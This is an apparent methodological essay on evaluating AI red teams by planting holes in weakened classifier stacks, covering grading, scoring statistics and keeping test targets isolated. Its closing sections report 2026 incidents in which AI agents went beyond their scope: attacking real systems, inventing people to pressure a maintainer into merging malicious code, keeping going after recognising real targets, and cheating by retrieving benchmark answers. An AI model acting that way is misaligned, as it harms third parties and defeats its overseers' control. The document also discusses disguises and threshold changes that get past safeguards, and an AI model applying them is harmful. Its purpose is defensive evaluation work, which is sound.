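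A red team may send thousands of requests, far more than a tester will want to repeat for every hole. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on randomness in jailbreak tests, describes a statistical method by Feng and colleagues for predicting an attack's success over many attempts from a small sample. For example, 100 attempts can be used to predict how likely the attack is to succeed at least once in 1,000. A tester could use this to estimate whether a hole that rarely lets an attack through will matter over a whole campaign.

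### Grading the answer

Getting a request past the classifiers achieves nothing if the model answers only with generalities. Sharma and colleagues measure how useful an answer is by comparing it with answers from an undefended, helpful-only model. They collect five of that model's answers to the plain question, and a language model lists the key facts in each, grouped by topic. They then merge the lists into one rubric, keeping the topics that most of the answers share. The rubric leaves out words that appear in the question, so an answer earns nothing for repeating them.

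For a Stilton recipe, the rubric might have 12 topics, including the mould culture, the amount of salt, and when to pierce the cheese. An undefended answer typically covers about two-thirds of the rubric, so suppose the average is eight. Anthropic's bounty programmes required half the undefended score, which would be four topics here. For their later automated tests, Sharma and colleagues required only a quarter of the undefended score and at least two topics, but a language model also had to confirm that the answer covered enough to answer the original question. A tester has to choose a standard before the trial, because an answer with three topics would fail the first and could pass the second.

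Before scoring an answer, the grader for the automated tests checks whether the request could have produced disguised text. If so, it works out how to decode the answer and rewrites it in plain English. Without this step, a red team that got a complete but disguised recipe might score zero.

The choice of grader can greatly change the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks written in low-resource languages, for which models have little training text. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time on average when graded by keyword matching, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the same kind of attack with detailed scoring instructions. Keyword checks commonly look for stock refusal phrases, so they can count a garbled or useless answer as a success. A tester who used one to certify a hole might send a red team to look for harmful instructions that the model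 never gives.

Language models also make mistakes as graders. *The Great Pretender* cites a study by Schwinn and colleagues in which such graders were on average only slightly better than a coin flip at judging attack results. That average may not apply to a grader with a detailed rubric, but red teamers fooled Anthropic's rubric-based grader with long, padded answers. A person should therefore read the answers used to certify each hole, which takes little time because a handful of good answers is enough. The automated grader can grade the larger number of answers in the trial itself, after the tester has tried it on answers that should clearly pass or fail.

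To make the grade fairer, the tester should grade only the text that reached the user. When Cunningham and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, they graded each answer as a whole but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attackers' success. The user might already have read the useful part before the classifier flagged the answer.

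The tester should also send each request to the undefended model. When Sharma and colleagues replayed red-team prompts, most failed even on a helpful-only model, because the red teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. For their automated tests, the researchers discarded prompts that failed on an undefended model. If a disguised request for Stilton gets nothing useful from the undefended model, the disguise is the problem, and the tester can't use that request to check whether the hole is reachable.

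### Testing the edges

Besides the matched questions about Stilton and cheddar, a containment check should include the borderline cases ruled out in advance, such as a brie with blue veins, and requests in other languages or formats. Every request outside the hole should get the same result from both stacks.

A target that blocks all of 300 cheddar requests could still miss up to about 1% of such requests, at 95% confidence. A red team that sends thousands of requests might find one of these misses before it finds the planted hole. The reference stack may miss requests at the same rate, so the tester should compare the two stacks' miss rates rather than require zero misses. A target with a raised threshold fails this check by design because the change affects every subject.

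The width of the hole also matters. Kiele and colleagues measure how subtle a bug is by the share of tests in a large suite that it causes to fail. A tester could similarly record the share of varied blue-cheese requests that get a useful answer. If nearly all do, the first plain question will reveal the hole, but if only one in 500 does, finding it may depend as much on luck as on skill.

When a target has several holes, the tester should repeat the checks with all of them open. Charoosaei and colleagues let planted bugs accumulate in one program and reran each test with the others present. The other bugs changed the outcome in only 55 of 44,974 runs. Holes made with separate exemption rules may be nearly as independent. Holes made by retraining are more likely to affect each other, since retraining one classifier to miss both blue cheese and yogurt changes the same weights.

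Software updates can also close a planted hole after it has been checked. Charoosaei and colleagues followed their bugs through later versions of the projects and found that 9–17% disappeared because developers had rewritten the code around them. If a developer updates any layer of the stack during a trial, the tester should confirm that every hole is still open.

### Can anyone find it?

Charoosaei and colleagues needed to exclude equivalent mutants, which are code changes that don't affect a program's behavior. They started with bugs that the projects' own tests had missed. For each bug, a language model had up to eight attempts to write a test that passed on the correct version and failed on the faulty one. They kept the bug only if an attempt succeeded. In two projects 41% of the bugs qualified, and in the third 72% did. The eighth attempt added at most about 4% of the bugs kept, so a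 few more attempts would probably not have added many.

The language model was given both versions of the code, however, so the filter shows that someone who knows exactly what changed can trigger the bug. This is closer to checking that a hole is reachable than to checking that a searcher could find it. When the model had only the faulty code, its tests exposed just 2–5% of the same bugs. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model's task was to cover the changed lines and it kept revising tests that failed on the faulty code. Still, a hole isn't necessarily findable just because the person who planted it can get through.

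A fairer check uses a tester who had no part in building the target, has about the same skill as the red team, and gets the same instructions, access, tools and time. One failure doesn't prove that a hole is too hard to find. If half of competent testers would find it in the time allowed, a single tester will miss it half the time, but three working separately will all miss it only one time in eight.

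People who plant holes should be especially careful if they know the red team's usual methods. Kiele and colleagues asked language models to write bugs that a program's existing tests would miss, and confirmed that the bugs were real with a much larger hidden test suite. On one set of problems, the models succeeded 87.7% of the time when they could see the existing tests and 12.2% when they could not. A tester with a list of a vendor's standard attacks could probably design holes that none of those attacks would find. Such holes would be a good test of whether the vendor can go beyond its routine, but the outside tester should try the standard attacks first to confirm that they miss the holes.

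If the tester keeps only holes that somebody else has found, the target will lack the ones that might distinguish an exceptional red team. One solution is to keep unfound holes that passed the other checks, and give red teams credit for finding them without penalising misses.

### Findings outside the answer key

Even after all these checks, the answer key lists only what the tester planted. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example from a system in which AI agents write software and automated gates decide whether to accept it. To test the gates, Philipp's team of agents sent 61 deliberate defects through them. For each kind of defect, evidence from outside the component under attack, such as an independent program's verdict, established the truth.

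The gates accepted 14 of the 61 defects at first and none after repairs. The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of defects, since the gates caught all 39 in one class but accepted 14 of the 22 in the other five. Philipp also cautions that the repairs addressed these same defects, so the final result doesn't show that the gates would stop new variants.

The list of defects was incomplete even during the experiment. After the first repair to one gate, an outside reviewer devised two variants that got past it, and these were added to the list. An agent found another of the six gaps that Philipp reports without a planted defect, by looking up every place where one of the strongest checks was used. The check worked every time it ran, but no rule required anyone to run it.

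A safeguard stack may well have holes that nobody planted. Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure acted as jailbreaks during development and red teaming, and they warn that even a perfect classifier is useless if it is misconfigured. A tester who has spent weeks on the classifiers may not have checked the infrastructure. Statistical methods can estimate how many unplanted holes remain, but each one the red team reports needs its own review.

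The reviewer should first repeat the attack on both stacks and grade the answers with the rubric used for the planted holes. If the attack works only on the weakened target, the planted hole may be wider than the tester recorded, or the edit may have accidentally opened a second one. The team should get credit either way, and the tester should correct the record before grading anyone else. If the attack works on both stacks, the team has found an unplanted hole, and marking the report wrong because that hole isn't in the answer key would penalise the most useful result of the trial. The deployed product may have the same hole, so the reviewer should tell the developer without waiting for the trial to end.

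## What does a red team's score on planted holes tell you?

If a weakened target contains ten planted holes that have passed every check and a red team finds seven, the team's detection rate is 70%. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, writes the same measure for software testing as s(t)/S, where S is the number of planted faults and s(t) is the number testers have found by time t. Time matters because a team that has found seven holes after two days might have found nine after a week, so two teams' rates are comparable only if both had the same number of hours.

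### How precise is seven out of ten?

Ten planted holes are too few to measure a team's ability precisely. If a team finds seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run detection rate is about 35% to 93%. A team that finds 35% of such holes in the long run would find seven or more out of ten about one time in 40.

If a rival team finds four of ten, the gap looks large but is only weak evidence that the first team is better. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, which means two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time. The next table shows what happens if the two rates stay the same and the number of holes grows.

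| Holes per team | Holes found | 95% interval for the better team | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 and 4 | 35–93% | 0.37 |
| 20 | 14 and 8 | 46–88% | 0.11 |
| 30 | 21 and 12 | 51–85% | 0.04 |
| 50 | 35 and 20 | 55–82% | below 0.01 |

A tester needs about 50 holes per team for an 80% chance of telling apart two teams that find 70% and 40% of holes on average. With ten per team, the chance is about one in eight. Thirty would be enough if the teams scored exactly 70% and 40%, but scores vary from trial to trial.

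These calculations assume that each team attacked its own set of holes. If both attack the same set, the tester can ignore the holes that both found or both missed and compare only the rest. This helps most when the weaker team never finds a hole that the stronger one misses. About 25 shared holes then give the same 80% chance. If the two teams' finds are unrelated, the tester still needs about 45. With ten shared holes, one team would have to find at least six that the other missed for the difference to reach the usual 0.05 standard, even if the other team found none that it missed.

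A tester who can't build a target with 50 holes could run five trials with ten new holes each. Repeating a trial with the same holes is less useful, because a human team remembers where they are. An automated red team can start each run with no memory of the last, so reruns show how much of its score was luck. But if it finds the same seven holes in five runs, the tester has still tried it on only ten holes.

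Similar holes also tell you less about a red team than the same number of different ones. If a single disguise gets through five of the ten holes, half of a team's score depends on whether it thinks of that disguise. The tester should then count the five as one hole, or at least report a separate score for each kind of hole.

### Estimating how many unplanted holes remain

The same red team may also find holes that nobody planted. If it finds 14 of these, the tester can use the detection rate to estimate how many it missed. Assume for now that planted and unplanted holes are equally easy to find. The team should then have found about the same share of each, so if U is the total number of unplanted holes,

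7/10 = 14/U

U = 14 × 10 / 7 = 20

The team has found 14 of the 20, so about six remain.

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this method for computer programs. Rudner (1977), in *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, traces it to his internal memoranda, and the bibliography *Publications of H.D. Mills* (2017) dates his technical report *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs* to July 1970. Biologists had long estimated animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and checking what share of a later catch carried the mark. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, gives the general formula

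N = n(r − k)/k

where n is the number of planted errors, r is the number of errors the testers found, and k is how many of those were planted. In the example, n is 10, r is 21 and k is 7.

The estimate of six remaining holes is very uncertain. If the team had found six planted holes instead of seven, the estimate would be nine, and if it had found eight, it would be between three and four. Rudner's method gives a 90% confidence interval of about 15 to 35 unplanted holes in total, so about one to 21 could remain. Even that range is rough, because the method approximates the possible results with a bell curve, which works poorly for numbers this small.

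Extreme scores cause worse problems. If the team finds all ten planted holes, the formula gives zero remaining holes, however many the team missed. If it finds none, the formula divides by zero. Rudner replaces the zero with a half and acknowledges that the choice is arbitrary. Farr cites a warning from Schick and Wolverton that testers should find more than 20 planted errors on average for the estimate to be close to unbiased. A team that finds 70% of planted holes would need about 30 of them to reach that number.

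The tester also has to decide what counts as one hole. Fourteen differently worded requests for a Stilton recipe may all get through the same hole, and counting them separately would raise the estimate of unplanted holes from one or two to 20. A workable rule is to count two reports as one hole if a single fix stops both.

### What if planted holes are easier to find?

Farr thinks the method's biggest drawback is its assumption that planted errors are distributed like real ones. He calls this impossible to check, especially late in a program's development, when testers have removed the easy errors and only subtle ones remain. A safeguard stack that several red teams have already attacked is in a similar state. Planted holes may be easier to find than the real ones that remain, for instance because the tester kept only planted holes that somebody else had managed to find.

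Suppose the team is twice as likely to find a planted hole as an unplanted one. It found 70% of the planted holes, so it probably found 35% of the others. The total number of unplanted holes is then 14 / 0.35 = 40, and 26 remain unfound instead of six.

| Chance of finding a planted hole, compared with an unplanted one | Share of unplanted holes found | Estimated total | Still remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
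| The same | 70% | 20 | 6 |
| 1.5 times as high | 47% | 30 | 16 |
| Twice as high | 35% | 40 | 26 |

The red team's report is the same in all three rows, so we can't tell from it which row is right. "Twice as easy" is also ambiguous. If it means that the team finds planted holes at twice the rate per hour, the team would have found about 45% of the unplanted holes when it had found 70% of the planted ones, and the estimate would be 31 unplanted holes, with 17 remaining. A tester who publishes an estimate should give the result for several assumptions about difficulty.

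Rudner suggests planting errors in the same proportions as the real ones. In one example, 60% of a program's errors are easy to find, 30% are of medium difficulty and 10% are hard, and the tester plants 100 errors in that mix. A debugger then finds 580 errors, of which 29 are planted. The formula correctly gives a total of 580 × 100 / 29 = 2,000 errors, including the planted ones, even though the debugger found no hard errors. Rudner chose those figures to match the expected result exactly. If the debugger's 580 errors included 26 planted ones instead of 29, the estimate would be 2,231.

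To copy this approach, a tester would need to know what mix of holes the real stack contains. The best available guide is the record of holes that earlier red teams found, but it leaves out the holes they all missed, which probably include many of the hardest to find. Planting holes to match that record would be better than planting whatever is easiest to build, but the resulting estimate would probably still be too low.

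### Comparing two teams without planting anything

Two independent red teams can provide an estimate of the total number of holes without any being planted. If the first team finds n holes, the second finds r, and k of these are found by both, the estimated total is n × r / k. This method is capture–recapture, with the first team's finds as the marked animals and the second team's as the later catch. Rudner credits M. Hyman with suggesting it for software.

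Suppose one team finds 14 holes in the reference stack, another finds ten, and five are on both lists. The estimated total is 14 × 10 / 5 = 28. Together the teams have found 19 different holes, so about nine remain. The comparison also gives each team a detection rate. The first team found five of the second team's ten holes, or 50%, and the second found five of the first team's 14, or 36%. The method uses real holes, so the tester doesn't have to worry about whether planted ones are realistic.

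However, the overlap between two lists can also depend on factors other than the number of holes. According to Rudner, debuggers who use different techniques find too few of the same errors, which makes the estimate too high. If some errors are easier than others for everyone, both debuggers find mostly the easy ones, and the estimate is too low. In another of Rudner's examples, there are 2,000 errors of unequal difficulty. One debugger finds 500 and the other 580, with 170 in common. The simple formula gives about 1,700 errors, which is about 300 too few.

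For red teams, underestimating the number of remaining holes is more dangerous than overestimating it. If two vendors run the same collection of published jailbreaks, their lists of holes may be nearly identical, and the formula will give an estimate close to zero. A tester should therefore hire teams with different methods and accept that the estimate may be too high.

Planted holes let the tester check for this problem, because the tester knows how many there are. Suppose two teams attack the same weakened target, and one finds seven of the ten planted holes while the other finds four. If three of those holes were found by both teams, the formula gives 7 × 4 / 3, or about nine, which is close to the true number. If the first team also found all four of the second team's holes, the formula gives seven. With only ten holes, an estimate 30% too low could be luck, but the same percentage error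 in a larger trial would suggest that the teams have similar blind spots. Their estimate for unplanted holes would then probably be too low as well. This check combines the two methods, and no published trial appears to have used it on red teams.

A third team makes the estimate more precise because it allows three comparisons instead of one. In one of Rudner's calculations, three debuggers find 25 errors each, and each pair has an average of seven in common. The estimated total is 89, with a 90% interval of 70 to 120. Two debuggers with seven errors in common would give the same estimate, but with an interval of 62 to 148. The calculation treats the three comparisons as independent, which isn't quite true because each debugger takes part in two of them.

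Farr objects that few organisations can afford duplicate testing teams, and that testing usually loses time first when a schedule slips. Rudner replies in effect that the extra work isn't all wasted, because each additional debugger finds errors that the others missed. That reply is stronger for safeguards than for most software, since developers often hire several red teams anyway, so the extra work is mainly comparing their reports.

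### Scoring a moved threshold

None of these counts works when the tester has only raised a threshold, because there is no particular hole to find. The tester can instead measure how much easier the weakened target is for the team to attack than the reference stack.

One measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a useful answer. Suppose a team makes 200 attempts on each stack without knowing which was weakened, and succeeds 12 times on one and twice on the other. If the stacks were equally strict, chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. The team could then say which stack is weaker and roughly by how much. The tester can check the team's answer by replaying a fixed set of attacks against both complete stacks. The replay needs the complete stacks because the effect of moving one threshold depends on how often the other layers miss the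 same attacks.

The 1% figure depends on attempts being independent, but ten of the 12 successes may come from a single disguise. The comparison is more reliable if several red teamers work separately and the tester calculates a success rate for each.

Another measure is the time to the first success, which is easy to understand but very noisy. Suppose the first success takes an average of 10 hours on the weakened target and 40 on the reference stack, and that on each stack the chance of success is the same in every hour of work. The team would break the reference stack faster about one time in five. Under the same assumption, a fourfold difference between two averages would fail the usual 5% significance test if each average came from three attempts, but would pass if each came from five.

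If the trial stops after 40 hours, the team will fail to break the reference stack in more than a third of attempts. The tester should record these results as "more than 40 hours" and analyze them with a method that accepts lower bounds, because leaving them out would make the reference stack look weaker than it is. Whatever a team learns on one stack will help it with the next, so half of the red teamers should start with the weakened target and half with the reference stack.

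### Requests answered and hours spent

A team's first success is weak evidence of what it can do with the rest of its time. Clymer and colleagues use a fuller measure, the safeguard evasion cost curve. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps someone would need help with. Each red teamer works through them in any order, and the curve shows how many that person has got answered after each hour of work.

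Here is an invented example with 20 requests and two red teamers who attack the same weakened target.

| Hours spent | Requests answered for A | Requests answered for B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | 1 |
| 40 | 9 | 18 |

A succeeds first and is well ahead after 20 hours. A probably found a separate trick for each of the easier requests and then ran out of ideas. B spent most of the trial developing one attack, which then worked on nearly everything. A developer worried about universal jailbreaks would rather hire B, but a trial that ended after 20 hours would have favoured A.

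The example also shows that extending a curve beyond the end of a trial is risky. In Clymer and colleagues' method, the developer combines the red teamers' curves and extrapolates a smooth trend. That suits their aim of estimating how much time a population of attackers would need. But no trend fitted to B's first 20 hours would predict 18 answers by hour 40. For grading a red team, the individual curves are more useful than the average, and the trial should last long enough for a slow method to succeed.

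A tester can draw one curve for the weakened target and another for the reference stack. If a red teamer needs 8 hours to get five answers from the weakened target and 30 hours to get five from the reference stack, the weakening saved the red teamer 22 hours. This comparison works for a raised threshold or a planted hole. With a planted hole, the tester should plot the requests that fall inside it separately, because the others ought to be equally hard on both stacks.

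The curves also connect a red team's skill to the developer's decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers can use red-team results to estimate the effort malicious users would need, then feed the estimate into a model of the overall risk. A slow red team makes that effort look greater than it is. If two teams attack the same weakened target and one takes 30 hours to get answers that the other gets in five, the developer has reason to distrust the slower team's times on the real product too.

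### The cost of false reports

A detection rate on its own rewards a team for reporting everything. Suppose a classifier's policy has 12 categories and the tester has removed three. A team that reports all 12 as unprotected has a detection rate of 100%, but the developer has learned nothing. The tester can prevent this by requiring a working attack for each claim and counting wrong claims.

*CTFBench* (Gulamov) applies this idea to AI auditors that check smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Each contract in one test set contains exactly one planted flaw, and the Vulnerability Detection Rate is the share of these flaws that the auditor finds. The Overreporting Index is the number of warnings per line of code in a second set of contracts, which have no flaws, so every warning is false. An index of 0.01 means one false warning per 100 lines.

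Gulamov plots each auditor's two scores on a chart. An auditor with a high detection rate and a high index is diligent but noisy, and somebody has to sort through its warnings. An auditor with low scores on both is conservative, and a lack of warnings from it doesn't mean the code is safe. An auditor that misses most flaws and raises many false alarms is unreliable. If one auditor detects more than another and raises fewer false alarms, it is better. Otherwise the choice depends on whether missed flaws or wasted time would harm the buyer more. Gulamov cites a comparison of eight conventional code-checking tools that missed about half of the vulnerabilities, while at least nine in ten of their warnings were false.

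Planting flaws, as this design does, would also work well for testing red teams. A tester could build ten copies of the safeguard stack with one hole in each, which would make it easier to match a report to a hole. The tester should also include some copies with no planted hole. Otherwise, the teams will learn to keep searching until they find one and then stop.

The false-alarm part is harder to transfer because even an unaltered copy may have unplanted holes, so somebody has to review each reported hole in that copy before counting the report as a false alarm. Gulamov has a language model, DeepSeek R1, judge three times whether each audit report describes the planted flaw, and averages the verdicts. This reduces the judge's random errors, but it doesn't provide three independent tests of the auditor because the judge reads the same report each time.

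Lines of code also have no obvious equivalent in a conversation with a chatbot. Reviewing time is a more practical measure. Suppose two teams each find the same 21 holes, but one submits 30 reports and the other 210. If each false report takes half an hour to check, the developer spends four and a half hours on the first team's false reports and about 95 on the second's. A single reviewer would need more than two working weeks to check the second team's false reports, which might delay fixes to the real holes.

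## Where can a weakened target run without causing harm?

A deliberate gap in the classifiers guarding a capable model is as dangerous as an accidental one. If a tester removes chemical weapons from the classifiers' coverage, a red teamer who finds the gap gets real instructions and can copy them down, and a better red team will collect more of them. The tester can reduce the danger by putting a less capable model behind the classifiers, having the classifiers protect a harmless topic instead of the dangerous one, or letting only vetted people see real content.

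### A less capable model

If tests show that a model can't meaningfully help someone cause large-scale harm, a tester can put it behind the weakened classifiers and let the red team keep every answer it gets. Clymer and colleagues built their safety case for a model that could give such help. The developer of a model that can't may make a simpler case that doesn't depend on safeguards. A model that anyone can already download without classifiers is a good candidate, because the trial gives the red team nothing it couldn't already get.

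The weaker model makes the trial less realistic, though. The model may lose track of an elaborate code that the product's model would follow, so an attack that works on the product could fail on the target. Its answers will probably be vaguer and less accurate, so an output classifier trained on good answers may score them differently. The tester would also have to retrain any linear probe.

To test an input classifier, the tester can leave out the main model. The target then shows the red team only whether a request got through, so it never produces a dangerous answer. Red teamers could exploit this by garbling a request until neither the classifier nor any model could understand it. The tester should therefore check in private that a real model can answer the requests that got through.

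### A harmless stand-in topic

If the classifiers guard a harmless topic, such as cheese-making in the earlier example, the tester can keep the product's own model. Clymer and colleagues allow a developer to replace dangerous requests with lower-risk ones only if the developer can justify the substitution. One justification they suggest is evidence that the developer trains the safeguards to refuse the replacements as thoroughly as the originals.

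For a weakened target, this condition applies to the reference stack. The ban on cheese-making advice has to be as strong as the ban on weapons advice before the tester plants any weaknesses. Otherwise the red team may get through because the developer trained the cheese classifiers carelessly, and its score will be a poor measure of how it would do against the weapons classifiers.

Training the cheese and nerve agent classifiers equally thoroughly requires the same method, a similar amount of data and the same limit on false alarms. It also requires either training the main model to refuse cheese questions or using a helpful-only model for both topics. Even then, one topic may be harder to guard than the other. Nerve agents have distinctive names, while a cheese recipe shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary cooking.

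A developer can check whether cheese, the harmless stand-in topic, is as hard to attack as weapons by applying each of a set of known disguises to one request on each topic and running both through the classifiers. This requires only saved text, not a model that answers the requests. If the classifiers miss 5% of the disguised weapons requests and 20% of the disguised cheese requests, attacks are, on average, four times as likely to succeed on cheese. Smaller differences take a lot of testing to find. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 10%, the developer needs about 435 attacks on each topic.

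The cheese classifiers also have to run alongside the real ones, because replacing them would give the red team a product without its weapons classifiers. But some of the real classifiers react to coded language on any subject, so they may block a disguised request that the tester meant to let through. Combining a stand-in topic with a less capable model avoids this conflict, because the tester can then safely switch off the real classifiers.

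Clymer and colleagues also point out that red teamers may find the answers to stand-in questions elsewhere on the internet. Anyone can submit a Stilton recipe from a cookbook, so the tester should grade the text the target produced. Another of their options is to give red teamers the correct answer in advance, so that nobody gains by already knowing it. The tester then has to watch for people who paste the answer into the conversation and get the model to repeat it.

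A tester could also use a mild version of the real topic. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could test their safeguards with malware tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If users can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with more dangerous tasks. But a red team that gets help with mild malware hasn't shown that it could get help with anything more dangerous.

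### Real content for vetted testers

Only real content tests the real classifiers without a substitute. Government testers have worked this way for some time, using versions of models with some or all safeguards off. They had established relationships with the developers, but a vendor competing for its first contract has not earned that trust. It makes sense to start vendors on a stand-in topic and use real content only with those that do well.

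Even the list of questions can be dangerous, because it may show an outsider which steps of a harmful project matter. Clymer and colleagues warn about this when they discuss stand-ins. The answers are usually more dangerous. A tester could withhold them from the red team by having the grader read each one and return only a score, but the red team would lose useful information, since people often improve an attack by reading what the model got wrong.

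A malicious employee or an intruder could misuse a weakened target, just as an outside tester could. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the same risk for helpful-only models and other internal versions with fewer safeguards. The target's answer key needs as much protection as the model, because anyone who reads it learns exactly how to get past the classifiers.

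I expect a stand-in topic to be the best choice for most trials, with real content reserved for questions that can't be answered with a stand-in.

### Keeping the target separate from the product

Most of the controls that a weakened target needs are ordinary security practice. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, has a guide to securing outside testers' access to advanced AI, which includes a matrix of access and risk and a chapter on security controls.

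The target should have its own endpoint (the network address that accepts requests) and its own credentials. No key should work on both the target and the product. Each red teamer should have a personal key, so that the developer knows who received a dangerous answer and can withdraw one person's access without stopping the trial.

The developer should log every request, each layer's decision and the text that reached the user, since all three are needed for scoring anyway. If the trial uses real content, the log will collect successful attacks and dangerous answers, so it will need the same protection as the target and a deletion date.

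The server should enforce an expiry date for both the keys and the target, because a calendar reminder won't help if its owner has moved to another project. Extending the trial should require a named person's approval. When the trial ends, the developer should delete the weakened classifiers or store them under a name that nobody could mistake for the current version.

The developer also has to keep the weakened configuration out of production. Its deployment software can reject any configuration with a trial label, but labels can disappear when someone copies a file, so the developer should test the live classifiers too. The best test requests are the ones that proved the planted hole exists. Staff can send them to the production classifiers every hour, without passing them on to the main model, and investigate if even one gets through. If the trial used a stand-in topic such as cheese-making,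 staff should send requests about weapons instead. The product has never banned cheese-making, so a cheese request getting through wouldn't indicate a problem, whereas a weapons request getting through could mean that the cheese classifiers have replaced the real ones.

Configuration mistakes, such as the misconfigured product settings that AISI reported to OpenAI in 2025 and the infrastructure bugs that Anthropic's researchers found, have undermined real safeguards. A tester who edits such settings on purpose could make the same kind of mistake.

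### The test-environment incidents of 2026

In July 2026, three organisations disclosed or discovered that AI agents had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out multi-step tasks. The agents reached the internet in a different way each time.

| Organisation running or reporting the test | How the agents reached the internet | What they targeted |
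|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI had allowed it | An open-source project and real people |
| Anthropic | A misconfigured test environment | Three organisations' systems |
| OpenAI | A software vulnerability in the sandbox | Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data |

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 tests of seven models on simulated computer networks. The institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

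In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. It stopped every run within an hour.

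AISI cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The agents misused access that AISI had given them, but did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's other systems.

Anthropic's agents were supposed to have no internet access. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. The prompt told Claude that it was offline, but a mistake in an environment supplied by the firm Irregular had left it connected. The oldest of the three models recognised that it had reached real systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5 also recognised this but then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest, an unreleased prototype,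 stopped on its own, though it still went further than Anthropic wanted. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic paused those evaluations while it introduced more safeguards.

AISI also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened its control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of each test, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments.

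### Which lessons apply to a chat target?

A chat target without tools can only return text. It can't open a GitHub account or upload malicious code, so any harm depends on what the reader does with its answers. Cutting such a target off from the internet is still sensible, but it won't stop a red teamer from remembering a dangerous answer. For human red teams, the choice of model and topic matters more than network isolation.

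If the attacker is an automated red team, however, the incidents apply almost directly. An agent that attacks a chatbot needs little beyond a connection to it, so the tester can install the agent's tools beforehand and block every other address. Since the prompt in Anthropic's tests was wrong about the connection, the tester should also try to reach outside addresses from the agent's machine before the trial starts.

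Logging and identity checks can weaken the isolation. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI kept some connections open for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company's own red-team agents then found vulnerabilities in almost all of those services, and these vulnerabilities gave the agents limited internet access. A tester could reduce this risk by having a separate machine collect the logs from outside, so the agent's machine never needs to send them.

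Live monitoring is useful for both kinds of red team. After the incidents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for real-time oversight and warned against relying on detection after the fact. For an automated red team, that means stopping actions outside the trial. When the target is a chat model, the tester could silently run the intact classifiers on every answer and withhold any that contains dangerous material the planted weakness was not meant to let through.

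AISI also found that some of its task prompts had wrongly led agents to believe they had to go beyond the task's scope to succeed. It suspects that nearly impossible tasks encourage models to break rules, although some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. Checking that a planted hole can be found is therefore a safety measure as well as a matter of fair scoring. Copies without a planted hole, which a tester needs to measure false alarms, are a particular problem because they may give an agent nothing to find. The tester should tell the agent that some copies may have no hole, that an empty report is acceptable, and which actions are out of scope. AISI, for example, hadn't explicitly told its agents to avoid social engineering.

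Instructions alone aren't enough, particularly when the environment contains something as valuable as an answer key. OpenAI's agents retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In an earlier AISI experiment, a sandboxed agent identified the institute by name and also identified one of its human operators. The answer key should therefore be on a system the agent cannot reach.

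Agents in AISI's tests also left accounts and instructions on GitHub, which later agents found and used. This matters for scoring, because repeated runs of an automated red team show how much its results vary by chance only if each run starts fresh. The tester should clear saved files and conversations between runs, and check that agents running at the same time can't exchange messages.

### Attacks that also work on the product

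A red team can develop an attack on a weakened target and then adapt it to the real product, much as government testers did with the less protected versions they received from Anthropic. The same process would help someone who wanted to misuse the product.

How much an attack transfers to the product probably depends on how the tester weakened the target. If the tester removed a subject from coverage, the red team may have succeeded with plain questions, which the product will block. Raising the threshold is riskier, because attacks get through more often and the attacker learns from each success which changes of wording help. A few more changes may then be enough to get past the original threshold.

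Testing on a harmless stand-in topic can still produce dangerous attacks, because a disguise that hides a cheese recipe from the classifier may also hide instructions for a weapon. The tester should replay every successful attack on the reference stack, first as the red team wrote it and then with a harmful request in place of the stand-in. Staff should do the second replay internally. The red team's contract can forbid using the attacks outside the trial, but the developer should still monitor the product for them.

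### Holes that nobody planted

When an attack also works on the reference stack, the developer should fix the product straight away but leave the weakened target unchanged until every team has finished, so that they all face the same test.

How quickly the developer must act depends on the kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly becoming public. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, so their one-month deadline for a response was short enough. They acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. If no fix is ready in time, the developer can restrict access to the model.

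A fix that blocks only the reported wording of an attack isn't much use. Clymer and colleagues propose testing fixes by making several variations of a jailbreak and giving each to a different red teamer. The developer can do the same with a hole it didn't plant, to see whether slightly changed versions of the attack still get through.

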